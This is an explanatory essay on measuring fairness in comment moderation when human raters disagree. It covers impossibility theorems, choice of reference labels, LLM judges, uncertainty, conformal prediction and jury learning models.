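x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and the same y only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the scorer identifies every violation with certainty. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human moderators, because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

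### Base rates come from the raters

The forum's owner doesn't know whether this trade-off applies, because the two pools' labels give different base rates. Under pool A's labels, the base rates are equal and the scorer already satisfies every criterion. Under pool B's labels, G breaks the rule twice as often as H, so any imperfect scorer must fail at least one criterion.

Perfect prediction doesn't help either, because no scorer can match both pools' labels perfectly. A scorer that matched pool B's labels perfectly would remove 20 comments from G and 10 from H. By pool A's labels, it would catch all of G's violations but only half of H's.

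The choice of raters does change base rates in real datasets. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) analysed four datasets on toxicity and hate speech and found that raters' gender and race significantly affected their labels, and that disagreement grew with the distance between groups, for example between irreligious and very religious people. Raters may disagree even when they notice the same things. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which raters highlighted the words that led to their labels, and looked at posts where raters split between "hate" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of all the words the pair highlighted were highlighted by both. Many of these raters were probably drawing the line in different places on the same evidence, though two people can also highlight the same word and read it differently.

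The shift can go in opposite directions for different groups. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half the ratings from members of the group each post was about. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Replacing outsiders with insiders could therefore change which group appears to attract the most toxic posts. (These are the groups that posts are about, whereas G and H are groups of speakers.)

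If a dataset shows that one group breaks a rule more often, the labels alone don't explain why. *Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2026) makes this point about the finding that raters label posts in African-American English as hate speech more often. Either the raters are biased or the posts are more offensive, and the paper says nobody can tell which is true without knowing whether the posts are actually hate speech. That seems too pessimistic when raters have misread a dialect, since people who know the dialect can correct them, but it seems right when everyone understands a phrase and still disagrees about whether it's hateful.

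Developers could also decide what the base rates should be. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) applies demographic parity when combining several raters' verdicts into reference labels. If the combined labels give G and H equal base rates, the impossibility results no longer apply. But the developer has then assumed that the groups break the rule equally often, which was part of the dispute. The assumption isn't always plausible. In one of the datasets, the two groups are comments that mention a group that faces discrimination and comments that don't. The first kind is probably abusive more often, because abuse often names its target.

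### Does the label measure the right thing?

Before choosing between pools A and B, the owner should find out whether the raters in each are trying to measure the same thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, an abstract quality such as incivility, from its operationalization, the procedure for measuring it. "Whatever most of pool A's raters call uncivil" is an operationalization. They argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

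One example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The care was meant for patients with the greatest needs, but the model predicted future costs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the model chose were Black. An audit that used costs as the reference label could have missed the problem, because the label contained the same error as the model.

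A civility label can have this kind of fault if raters mark down a dialect. Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways of checking, which they call aspects of construct validity, and a few suit the forum. A label has discriminant validity if it doesn't vary with things it shouldn't. The owner could test this by showing raters the same remark in two dialects and seeing whether their verdicts change. A label has convergent validity if it matches other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can be falsely reassuring, because the other measure may share the fault. For example, Pool A's labels will probably match the scores of a classifier that learned from similar raters.

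A label has predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes that aren't part of the label itself. If the purpose of "be civil" is to stop members from leaving, the owner could check whether people left discussions after the 10 disputed comments. If hardly anyone did, pool B's labels would look like the better measure for that purpose. That finding wouldn't persuade a member who thinks contempt is wrong even when nobody minds it.

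That member has a different concept of civility. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct "essentially contested" when people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They think such a construct is still worth measuring, but whoever measures it should state which understanding they are using. If pool A misread H's dialect, its labels are poor even as a measure of what pool A cares about, and better raters or instructions could fix them. But if pool A understood the comments and objects to sarcasm, both pools may have measured their own concept well.

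Replacing the pool with an LLM judge doesn't avoid this problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to LLM judges and treats the stability of a judge's scores as separate from their validity. A judge could flag the 10 sarcastic comments every time and still be measuring formality.

Jacobs and Wallach think that fairness is a contested construct too, and that arguments about its formal definitions are arguments about values. On the forum, someone who writes harmless comments will care most about the false positive rate, while a moderator who reviews removals will want to know whether a flag means the same thing for both groups. The formula shows when it's impossible to satisfy both, but the owner has to decide whose concern comes first.

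### A result for each pool

The owner could publish the audit under both pools, reporting a gap in false positive rates of zero under pool A and 9.7 percentage points under pool B. Members could then read the 10 comments that account for the difference, and would learn more from them than from either number. But someone has to define the pools, and a pool's majority can hide the same kind of dispute as the forum's majority. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, for example, raters often disagreed with others in their own group.

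Auditors also have to distinguish the effects of disputed labels from chance. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares error rates across languages for systems that moderate video, sound and text together, and counts a gap as a finding only if it passes a significance test. With so few comments, the forum's 9.7-point gap wouldn't pass a conventional test (p ≈ 0.10). If each group had posted 1,000 comments with the same percentages, the gap would pass easily under pool B's labels and still be zero under pool A's, so a larger sample would reduce the role of chance without showing which pool is right.

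No audit of a deployed scorer seems to have reported speakers' false positive rates under two rival sets of labels. The nearest evidence is from Suvarna and colleagues, who compared existing scorers with insiders' labels on 669 test posts. The table shows accuracy for posts about four of the eight groups. The second column shows the accuracy a scorer would have if it never flagged anything, calculated from the share of toxic posts in the full dataset.

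| Posts about | Never flagging | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 51.9% | 50.7% | 53.5% | 63.4% |
| Jewish people | 66.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% | 67.8% |
| Asian people | 55.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| Women | 61.5% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 76.6% |

All three scorers were more accurate on posts about women than on posts about Black people, and for OpenAI's tool the gap was 20 points. Part of that gap comes from base rates, since a scorer that never flagged anything would also be about 10 points more accurate on posts about women. Perspective's accuracy on posts about Jewish people is harder to explain this way, because it was well below what never flagging would have achieved. The test used only about 84 posts per group on average, so smaller gaps may be due to chance, and the posts came from a collection of machine-written statements.

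Suvarna and colleagues treat insiders' labels as the gold standard, so these figures don't show how outsiders would judge the scorers. The researchers also trained one model on three different sets of labels and tested each version against insiders' labels. It scored 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels, 74.9% when trained on everyone's majority label and 75.2% when trained on insiders' labels. The last two results differ by about two posts, which is weak evidence for preferring insiders' labels to a mixed majority.

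### The worst case over pools

An owner who doesn't want to choose a pool could judge the scorer by its largest gap under any pool. For the forum's scorer, the largest gap in false positive rates is 9.7 points. If the scorer stopped removing the 10 disputed comments, H's false positive rate would be 12.5% under pool A and 11.1% under pool B, compared with 12.5% for G under either pool, so the largest gap would shrink to 1.4 points.

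But by pool A's labels, the revised scorer catches only half of H's violations and all of G's. Readers in pool A who object to the missed comments would notice the difference. If the owner includes true positive rates, as equalized odds requires, the worst gap rises from 9.7 points to 50. So the original scorer is better if the test includes true positive rates, and the revised scorer is better if it doesn't.

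A useless scorer can also do well under a worst-case rule. If it removed no comments, both groups would have true positive and false positive rates of zero under every pool's labels. Removing every comment would also equalize the rates. The owner therefore has to set a minimum accuracy too, which again means deciding whose labels to use. Each pool the owner includes also gets something close to a veto, even one whose raters would excuse any abuse from their friends.

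### How many labels would have to change?

Without recruiting more pools, an auditor can test how much the result would change if some labels were different. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) flips a portion of the test labels and measures how much the gap between groups changes, then does the same with the training labels.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, instead calculate the highest and lowest error rates that are possible when a given share of a group's labels may be wrong. They were concerned that COMPAS's labels record arrests, while the courts want to predict offences, and some offenders are never arrested.

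Suppose we start from pool A's labels for the forum, and any five of H's labels could change in either direction. H's false positive rate is lowest if five of the mistaken removals are relabeled as violations, which gives 5/75, or 6.7%. It is highest if five of the correct removals are relabeled as mistakes, which gives 15/85, or 17.6%. G's rate of 12.5% falls inside that range, so five disputed labels are enough to make the scorer look biased against either group.

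Fogliato and colleagues found that conclusions about COMPAS were fragile too. COMPAS passed a standard calibration test, but it would have failed if just 20 white defendants with the same risk score had been relabelled as undetected reoffenders. A second tool, which the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data, was clearly miscalibrated according to the labels, but the miscalibration could have disappeared if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Doubt about labels can therefore undermine a finding of bias as well as a finding of fairness.

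They also tested whether COMPAS's unequal error rates were a harmless by-product of unequal base rates. They assumed that white defendants had really reoffended as often as black defendants and that the additional offenders had gone undetected. The disparities grew under most ways of dividing those offenders between high and low risk ratings. Equal base rates remove the mathematical obstacle, but a particular scorer can still be unfair.

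These limits are wide because they allow for extreme cases, such as every wrong label having the same risk score. A forum can narrow them by counting only changes that at least one real rater would endorse. The range would also mean something different for a forum, because better records could reveal whether a defendant reoffended but not whether a fully understood piece of sarcasm was uncivil.

### Comparing decisions without a reference

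Yu and colleagues use a criterion, differential parity, that doesn't require choosing a reference. It compares two sets of decisions about the same items and requires the difference between them to be unrelated to group. If R₀ and R₁ are the two decisions about a comment, R₀ − R₁ must have the same distribution in groups G and H.

If a removal or a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0, subtracting pool A's verdicts from the scorer's decisions leaves an average of 0.10 for both groups, so the scorer is stricter than pool A by the same amount for each. Subtracting pool B's verdicts leaves 0.10 for G and 0.20 for H, so the scorer is harsher on H relative to pool B. Yu and colleagues count a difference as a relative bias if it is statistically significant and larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and this one narrowly qualifies (p ≈ 0.05, 0.28 standard deviations). The owner can also compare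 the pools directly. Pool A is harsher on H than pool B is, and the criterion doesn't require deciding which pool is correct.

Equalized odds is less neutral than differential parity, which gives the same answer whether the raters' or the scorer's decisions are the reference. Switching the reference from the raters' decisions to the scorer's turns equalized odds into predictive parity, so the result of an audit could depend on which side the auditor treats as correct.

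The proposed test has limits, though. If a scorer learned from pool A, its agreement with pool A may only mean that it learned that pool's bias. The test also compares only averages. Suppose the scorer removed 10 of H's comments that a pool accepts and kept 10 that the pool condemns, while agreeing with the pool on every comment from G. The average difference would be zero for both groups, and the test would miss 20 disagreements, all about H's comments. Yu and colleagues report error rates below 10% for their method, but they tried it on ratings of facial beauty and on PhD admissions, where nobody was applying a community rule.

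### Fairness to the raters

All these measures compare groups of speakers or groups of people the posts are about. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) instead test whether a model works less well for some raters than for others. They treat each rater's own label as correct for that rater, then compare the model's accuracy for the quarter of raters who agree least with the majority with its accuracy for everyone else.

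A model trained on majority labels was 14 percentage points less accurate for dissenters, the raters who vote against the majority, on offensive tweets and on irony, and 20 points less accurate for them on a dataset about racial bias in toxicity ratings. A model that learned to predict individual raters' labels cut the gaps to 7, 12 and 5 points respectively. The size of the first model's gaps isn't very surprising, since it learned to predict the majority. The improvement is more informative because it shows that some dissent follows a pattern a model can learn.

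Some of the dissenters may also have been careless. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate careless labels from real disagreement, and that a coordinated group acting in bad faith could gain influence over such a model.

On the forum, the scorer agrees with pool A on about 180 of the 200 comments and with pool B on about 170, so it treats the two pools fairly equally. The additional disagreements with pool B, which account for the five-point gap, are all about H's comments. Xu and Jurgens observe that fairness evaluations in this field mostly report gaps without specifying what outcome would be fair. A forum that closed the gap between its raters would still have to decide whether to remove the 10 comments.

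### Should the scorer ignore who is speaking?

A simpler approach than these measures, and many people's first idea of fairness, is to hide the author's identity from the scorer so that the same words always get the same score. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it works well for spam or overlong titles.

*When to Invoke* (2026) applies a related idea by putting different groups into the same hateful sentence and measuring how much a model's toxicity judgement varies. If a model condemns an insinuation about one group but allows it about another, the owner probably has something to fix. But changing the group can also change what the sentence means. One post in Suvarna and colleagues' dataset says that all Asians love kung fu movies, which repeats a stereotype, whereas the same sentence about Norwegians would be odd but wouldn't repeat one.

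Hiding the author from the scorer causes more trouble when the norm itself depends on who is speaking, as it does for reclaimed slurs in some communities. Suppose members of the targeted group post 60 comments containing a slur, outsiders post 40 with identical wording, and the community accepts the members' comments but forbids the outsiders'. A scorer that uses only the text has to treat all 100 alike, so it either removes the members' 60 acceptable comments or misses all 40 violations. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a scoring rule can be biased between groups even without access to people's group membership, and here the lack of access causes the problem.

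To give the scorer that information, the platform would have to ask members about their race or sexuality, or guess from what they have posted. Xu and Jurgens warn that collecting such data can invade people's privacy and misrepresent them. The platform would probably guess wrong most often about people who don't write as it expects members of their group to write. A community can reasonably decide that these risks are too high and ban the word for everyone. The scorer would then apply the rule correctly without knowing who was speaking, and insiders who objected would have to persuade the community to change the rule.

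If the community keeps the exception, its auditors need raters who know who wrote each comment. Raters who saw only the text might label all 100 comments as violations. If a scorer then removed all 100, the auditors would count no false positives, even though the community's norm allowed 60 of those comments.

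## How can a scorer be tested without an agreed answer key?

A forum's owner can audit a scorer under several pools of raters, but a company comparing a scorer with its human moderators usually chooses one set of labels and counts mistakes. Meta has reported such a result for the language models that increasingly moderate Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the Guardian that the models make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more violations. But staff told the newspaper that the models often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get those decisions corrected.

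Both accounts could be true. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. At that volume, a model that errs slightly less often than a person will still remove many harmless posts.

Some errors are beyond dispute and can be counted without a panel of raters. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action, then said its automated protections had acted wrongly. But before a scorer's decision about a sarcastic reply can be counted as a mistake, someone has to decide what the right answer was.

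### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using the model. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions. A model could therefore score higher than an ordinary reviewer on this test partly by predicting senior reviewers' decisions better. Matching senior reviewers is a reasonable goal for a company that wants consistent enforcement, but it doesn't show that users would agree with the decisions.

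For its regular reports, Meta has people label a sample of the posts it acted against. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of those actions at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so the other 8% or 9% were mistakes by Meta's own count.

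This works like a majority vote of three. If 60% of Meta's reviewers would remove a particular post, the removal has about a 35% chance of counting as a mistake, because the result depends on which reviewers were on duty.

Changes in labelling can substantially alter Meta's prevalence figures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. People probably agree more about nudity than about incivility, so labels for incivility could be even less stable.

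A lead of 13% may also depend on very few cases. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the model makes 87. If the reference label changed in seven cases that the model got right and the humans got wrong, the model would have 94 mistakes and the humans 93.

Meta's statement gives only an average, without the humans' error rate, the number of cases or the policies tested. When Meta (2026) announced the new systems in March, its examples were mostly scams, impersonation of celebrities and sexual solicitation. For solicitation, the models caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. An average of 13% could combine large gains in areas like these with no improvement on harassment. Meta presumably has the figures for a breakdown, since its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for different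 kinds of violation. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms in general have disclosed little about how they test their automated systems.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable answer

Meta's labels come from forced choice, where each rater must pick one verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with response-set rating, where raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

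Suppose 40% of the news forum's raters think that only "toxic" fits the "genius" reply, 40% think that only "not toxic" fits, and 20% consider both answers reasonable. Under forced choice, the last group has to pick one. If f is the share of that group who pick "toxic", the share of all raters who answer "toxic" is 0.4 + 0.2f. This share is 40% if the whole group gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and 60% if the whole group prefers to be strict. A forum that removes comments when 50% of raters answer "toxic" would keep the reply in the first case and remove it in the second, even though each rater interprets the reply the same way in both cases.

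With response sets, 60% of the raters accept "toxic" and 60% accept "not toxic". The owner can see that both verdicts have majority support.

Forced choice can also make two different communities look the same. If half the raters answer "toxic", the forum may consist of two opposed camps, or every rater may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Any decision would annoy half the members in the first case and nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even if raters make no mistakes, unless there is an option for every set of answers a rater could find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option meaning "both are reasonable" is enough.

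The researchers separate the sources of variation with a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

θ lists the shares of raters who hold each view on careful reflection, here 40% for only "toxic", 20% for both and 40% for only "not toxic". E describes how often raters slip and mark a set they don't really believe in. F describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer but may give only one. O lists the shares that the researcher finally observes. If a tenth of each 40% group slips and marks both answers, Eθ becomes 36%, 28% and 36%, and the observed share for "toxic" could be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

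The formula assumes that slips and forced picks don't depend on who the rater is. That is a strong assumption for a rule like "be civil", because people who dislike conflict may be more likely to choose "toxic" when they could accept either answer.

Forced choice is a particular problem when people and models resolve the same doubt differently. Suppose an LLM judge and the raters find the same answers reasonable for every comment, but when both answers are reasonable, the judge picks "toxic" and the raters pick "not toxic". The majority label for the "genius" reply is "not toxic" and the judge's usual answer is "toxic", so a conventional test marks the judge wrong. Another judge that interprets the forum's comments less accurately could score higher by picking "not toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable.

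In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that this mismatch harmed the choice of judge more than raters' mistakes did. Raters' mistakes affect the scores of all the judges, so they change the ranking less. The fuller set of options also saved money, because one rating per item with those options led to about as good a choice of judge as three forced choices.

### How far the usual test can go wrong

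Guerdan and colleagues then tested five models as judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, each rated for toxicity by several people. Raters had to pick a single answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who didn't pick "toxic" would also have accepted it. They called this share β and tried values from 0 to 0.4. For each value, they calculated how often a judge's decision to keep or remove a comment matched the raters' decision at a 50% cut-off.

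The usual test counts how often a judge matches the majority label. That test selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every value of β, but another judge did better at the higher values. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the raters' decisions.

| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

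At β = 0.3, the conventional choice's rate of matching decisions was 29 percentage points lower than Mistral Small's, a relative drop of about 34%. The study was later presented at NeurIPS as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). daily.dev describes experiments with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, and a PaperNotes summary of the conference version puts the largest improvement at 31%.

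The size of the drop depends on β, which nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues defend a value of 0.3 by noting that the two judge models closest to human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and a model's habits are weak evidence about people's habits.

Mistral Small's results also look like those of a judge that flags almost every comment. As β rises, more comments pass the raters' cut-off, so such a judge would go from nearly always wrong to always right without changing its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the usual test can select the wrong judge if many raters would accept both answers, but not that Mistral Small would moderate a forum well.

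Once the owner has response sets, a test could count an answer as wrong only if most raters consider it unreasonable. Either verdict on the "genius" reply would then pass. That seems right for one comment, but a scorer could remove every contested comment by group H and keep every contested comment by group G, and the test would count no errors, so the owner would still need to compare how the scorer treats the two groups.

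### Is the scorer unsure where people disagree?

The scorer can also escalate contested cases to a moderator. To do this, it has to identify them, and a score close to 0.5 seems the obvious sign.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial model as a scorer on 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The model, which the paper calls "System One" to keep it anonymous, returns a probability instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. Yadav compared how close each probability was to 0.5 with how evenly the human raters had split.

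The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. Yadav also checked whether the model's uncertainty could identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC here is the probability that a random comment from that quarter gets a higher uncertainty than a random comment from the rest. When the model put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. It gave 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", on which raters split 59 to 41.

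A moderator can be certain that "genius" is uncivil without knowing how many colleagues agree. Similarly, if a model consistently gives a comment the same reading, that doesn't show how many people would share it. Running the model again doesn't help, because System One's probability for the same comment typically varied by only about 0.01 over five attempts.

Asking narrower questions did help predict human disagreement. Yadav had the model label each comment separately for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit content and identity attacks, then averaged its uncertainty over the six labels. This average correlated at 0.60 with human disagreement and had an AUROC of 0.75. A model can have low uncertainty about whether a comment is toxic but high uncertainty about what is wrong with it, and the latter seems to be a better sign that people will disagree.

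On a smaller set of 435 comments, the narrower questions improved the AUROC of System One and of gpt-oss-120b, a general language model. They lowered it for Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, because these specialized models' confidence already tracked disagreement well. Yadav reports that the strongest language models don't need the narrower questions either. But Perspective and one version of Detoxify had already been trained on the test comments, so the specialized models' confidence might track disagreement less well on a forum whose members argue about different things.

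The choice of comments also affects the results. Yadav deliberately included a higher share of contested comments than ordinary traffic contains. On the smaller set, System One's confidence did slightly better than chance (0.56).

Yadav also compared System One with 14 leading language models on just 56 comments. Only GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly better at predicting the majority label, with an AUROC of 0.905 against System One's 0.829 (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.161). Yadav acknowledges that the comparison with the other 13 models only failed to find a difference. A sample this small could easily miss a large gap, so the result doesn't show that System One is as good as they are. Even with a larger sample, a forum's owner would only learn how well each model predicts the majority label.

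### What the removal threshold assumes

An accurate score still doesn't tell the owner which comments to remove. Let p be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, C_fn the cost of leaving a violation up (a false negative), and C_fp the cost of removing an acceptable comment (a false positive). Leaving the comment up has an expected cost of C_fn × p, and removing it has an expected cost of C_fp × (1 − p). Removal is the cheaper choice if

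C_fp × (1 − p) < C_fn × p

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a "genius" reply with p = 0.55 is removed. If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the reply stays up. The threshold falls to 0.25 if a missed violation is three times as bad.

No dataset contains these costs. A gaming forum and a support group for victims of abuse could get the same scores from the same scorer and reasonably choose different thresholds. Speakers and readers on the same forum may also want different thresholds. Following a simple majority label is still a choice about costs, because it treats the two as equal.

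On a contested case, p may be the share of raters who object to a comment rather than the probability that the comment is wrong. Yadav notes that an even split among raters doesn't mean a 50% chance that an action is objectively wrong. If p is a share of raters, the formula weighs the 55% who want the "genius" reply removed against the 45% who want to keep it, and the costs determine how much each person's view counts.

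The losses assigned to errors also affect which comments a moderator should see. Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 3, a missed violation as 1 and the moderator's time as 0.3 per comment. The expected loss from leaving a comment up is more than 0.3 if p is above 0.3, and the expected loss from removing it is more than 0.3 if p is below 0.9, so the owner should escalate everything in between. If the moderator has time for only one comment, the most divisive one isn't necessarily the best choice. A comment with p = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.5 if the scorer leaves it up. A comment with p = 0.8 divides people less, but has an expected loss of 0.6 even if the scorer removes it, which is the better action. Yadav found a similar conflict in the data. The narrower questions were better at finding disagreement, but System One's own confidence was better at predicting which automatic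 decisions would lead to large losses.

All of this requires scores that match the share of raters who object to a comment. With a threshold of 0.75, System One would remove comments it scores at 0.97, even though only about half the raters object to them on average. Yadav adjusted the scores to fit the raters' answers better, which reduced the average gap between the score and the share of raters who object from 33 percentage points to 13 on ordinary traffic. A gap of 13 points is still enough to put many comments on the wrong side of a threshold.

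### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose which cases to escalate, with a known error rate. It gives a set of plausible verdicts for each comment instead of a single verdict.

The owner might start with 99 labelled comments that the scorer hasn't trained on. For each one, the owner subtracts the probability the scorer gave to the reference label from 1, then sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and finds the 90th. If it is 0.6, the set for any new comment will contain every verdict with a probability of at least 0.4. The "genius" reply has 0.55 for "violation" and 0.45 for "acceptable", so its set contains both verdicts and it goes to a moderator. A comment with 0.9 for "violation" has only that verdict in its set, so the scorer can act alone. If new comments resemble the 99, the sets will include the reference label at least 90% of the time.

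The guarantee covers only the reference label. If that is the majority label, a set that includes the majority's side counts as a success even when raters split 51 to 49. The owner could instead use the verdict of one randomly chosen rater for each comment, so that the sets have to cover individual opinions. But the 90% is an average over all comments. If a tenth of the comments split raters evenly, a scorer could give a single verdict on each of them and miss only about 5% of the individual verdicts across all comments. It would stay within the permitted 10% if it did well on the easy comments, yet no contested case would reach a moderator.

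The method also can't fix a poor measure of uncertainty. If it were applied to a model like System One, it would enlarge the sets until they were right often enough, but many of the extra comments it escalated would be ones people largely agree on.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal scores to compare four small open models with human raters on four moderation datasets. Unlike System One, all four models were less certain about texts that divided the raters. But when they chose a rating that no human had chosen, the larger models (with seven or eight billion parameters) were more confident than the smaller ones. A forum's conformal set could then contain only that rating, and no moderator would review it.

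Some of those verdicts may be less unusual than they seem. The datasets used scales of four or five points, and three of them had fewer than six raters per text on average, so a model could differ from every rater by choosing a neighbouring point. In the fourth dataset, which had about 32 raters per text, the raters together chose 92% of the available ratings, so a model had little chance of picking one that nobody had chosen.

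### Counting agreed and contested cases separately

A tester who has response sets can divide the test cases by how much raters agree before counting results. If nearly all raters accept only one verdict on a comment, a scorer that gives the other verdict has made a mistake by almost anyone's standard. If raters are split, the tester can report how often the scorer gave each verdict and how often it escalated.

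This could change what a claim like Meta's means. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are contested, and the mistakes fall as follows:

| | Mistakes in 900 agreed cases | Mistakes in 100 contested cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model | 70 | 17 | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but it gets more of the agreed cases wrong. Its total is lower only because it matches the senior reviewers' decisions more often in disputed cases, which is plausible for a model trained on reviewers' past decisions. These numbers are invented, and real ones could just as well show a model that is far better on the agreed cases and no better on the disputed ones. Meta already collects second and third opinions on some of the posts it samples for precision. If it also does this when it tests models, it could publish this breakdown for at least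 those cases.

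## Can a scorer represent several standards at once?

Separating agreed cases from contested ones makes a test fairer, but the forum still has to handle the contested ones. Most scorers apply a single standard to them because their developers reduced each comment's ratings to one label before training. Other methods keep the individual ratings and postpone choosing between them.

### Soft labels

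The simplest method trains the model on a soft label, the share of raters who gave each verdict. Two of the forum's five raters objected to the "genius" reply, so its soft label for "uncivil" is 0.4, while its majority label is 0. Training penalizes each prediction q by its distance from the label s, usually with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 0, so training pushes the model to predict that the reply is certainly civil. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at q = 0.4. Five raters give only a rough estimate of the whole community's view, but the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comments. Xu and Jurgens also describe a variant that trains on both kinds of label, so that the soft labels discourage overconfidence about ambiguous texts.

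Soft labels should help with the fault Yadav found in System One, which gave very high scores to comments that split raters evenly. But a score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the same 40% of members object every time. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a scorer's designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many.

### A prediction for each rater

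A model can keep track of who objects by predicting each rater's answer separately. In one design, the raters share the part of the model that processes the comment, but each has their own final layer that predicts their answer. Each final layer is trained on only one person's labels, so it works poorly for people who rated few comments. When Mokhberian and colleagues tested this design on offensive tweets, its F1 for individual raters' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for a model that predicted the majority's answer for everyone.

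Their own method gives each rater a learned profile, a list of numbers that the model adds to the numbers representing the comment. A final layer, trained on all raters' labels, turns the sum into an answer. Training can also pull together the profiles of raters who gave the same text the same label and push apart the profiles of those who disagreed. This raised F1 to 0.70 on the offensive tweets, but on a dataset about irony the gain over the majority model was only about one point.

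Adding the two lists limits what a profile can record. If the final layer is linear, as the paper's description suggests, the result is a score for the comment plus a fixed amount for the rater. The profile can then show that Ann is strict, but not that she hates swearing and tolerates sarcasm. To learn that, a model has to combine the rater's and comment's features in a more complicated way, such as multiplying them.

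### A jury of predicted votes

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning model represents several standards at once by combining information about the comment, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

Before scoring a comment, the operator specifies a group or a particular person for each seat on a jury, usually of 12. The program randomly picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with other raters who match the same seats and returns the median verdict.

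Suppose the model predicts that everyone in group A would remove the "genius" reply and everyone in group B would keep it. A jury with eight seats for A and four for B removes the reply by 8 votes to 4. A jury with five seats for A and seven for B keeps it by 7 votes to 5. The reply and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the operator's choice of seats decides the outcome.

Members of real groups disagree, so the result also depends on which members the program draws. If 80% of A and 20% of B would remove the reply, about 70% of juries with eight seats for A would remove it, compared with about 21% of juries with five. The program shows the operator this spread along with the verdict. It can also find the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict.

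A standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. The jury model reduced this error to 0.61, and reduced the error for Black raters from 1.12 to 0.65. It also predicted the average rating of ten people more accurately (an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41), so modelling individuals may be worthwhile even for an owner who only wants the average.

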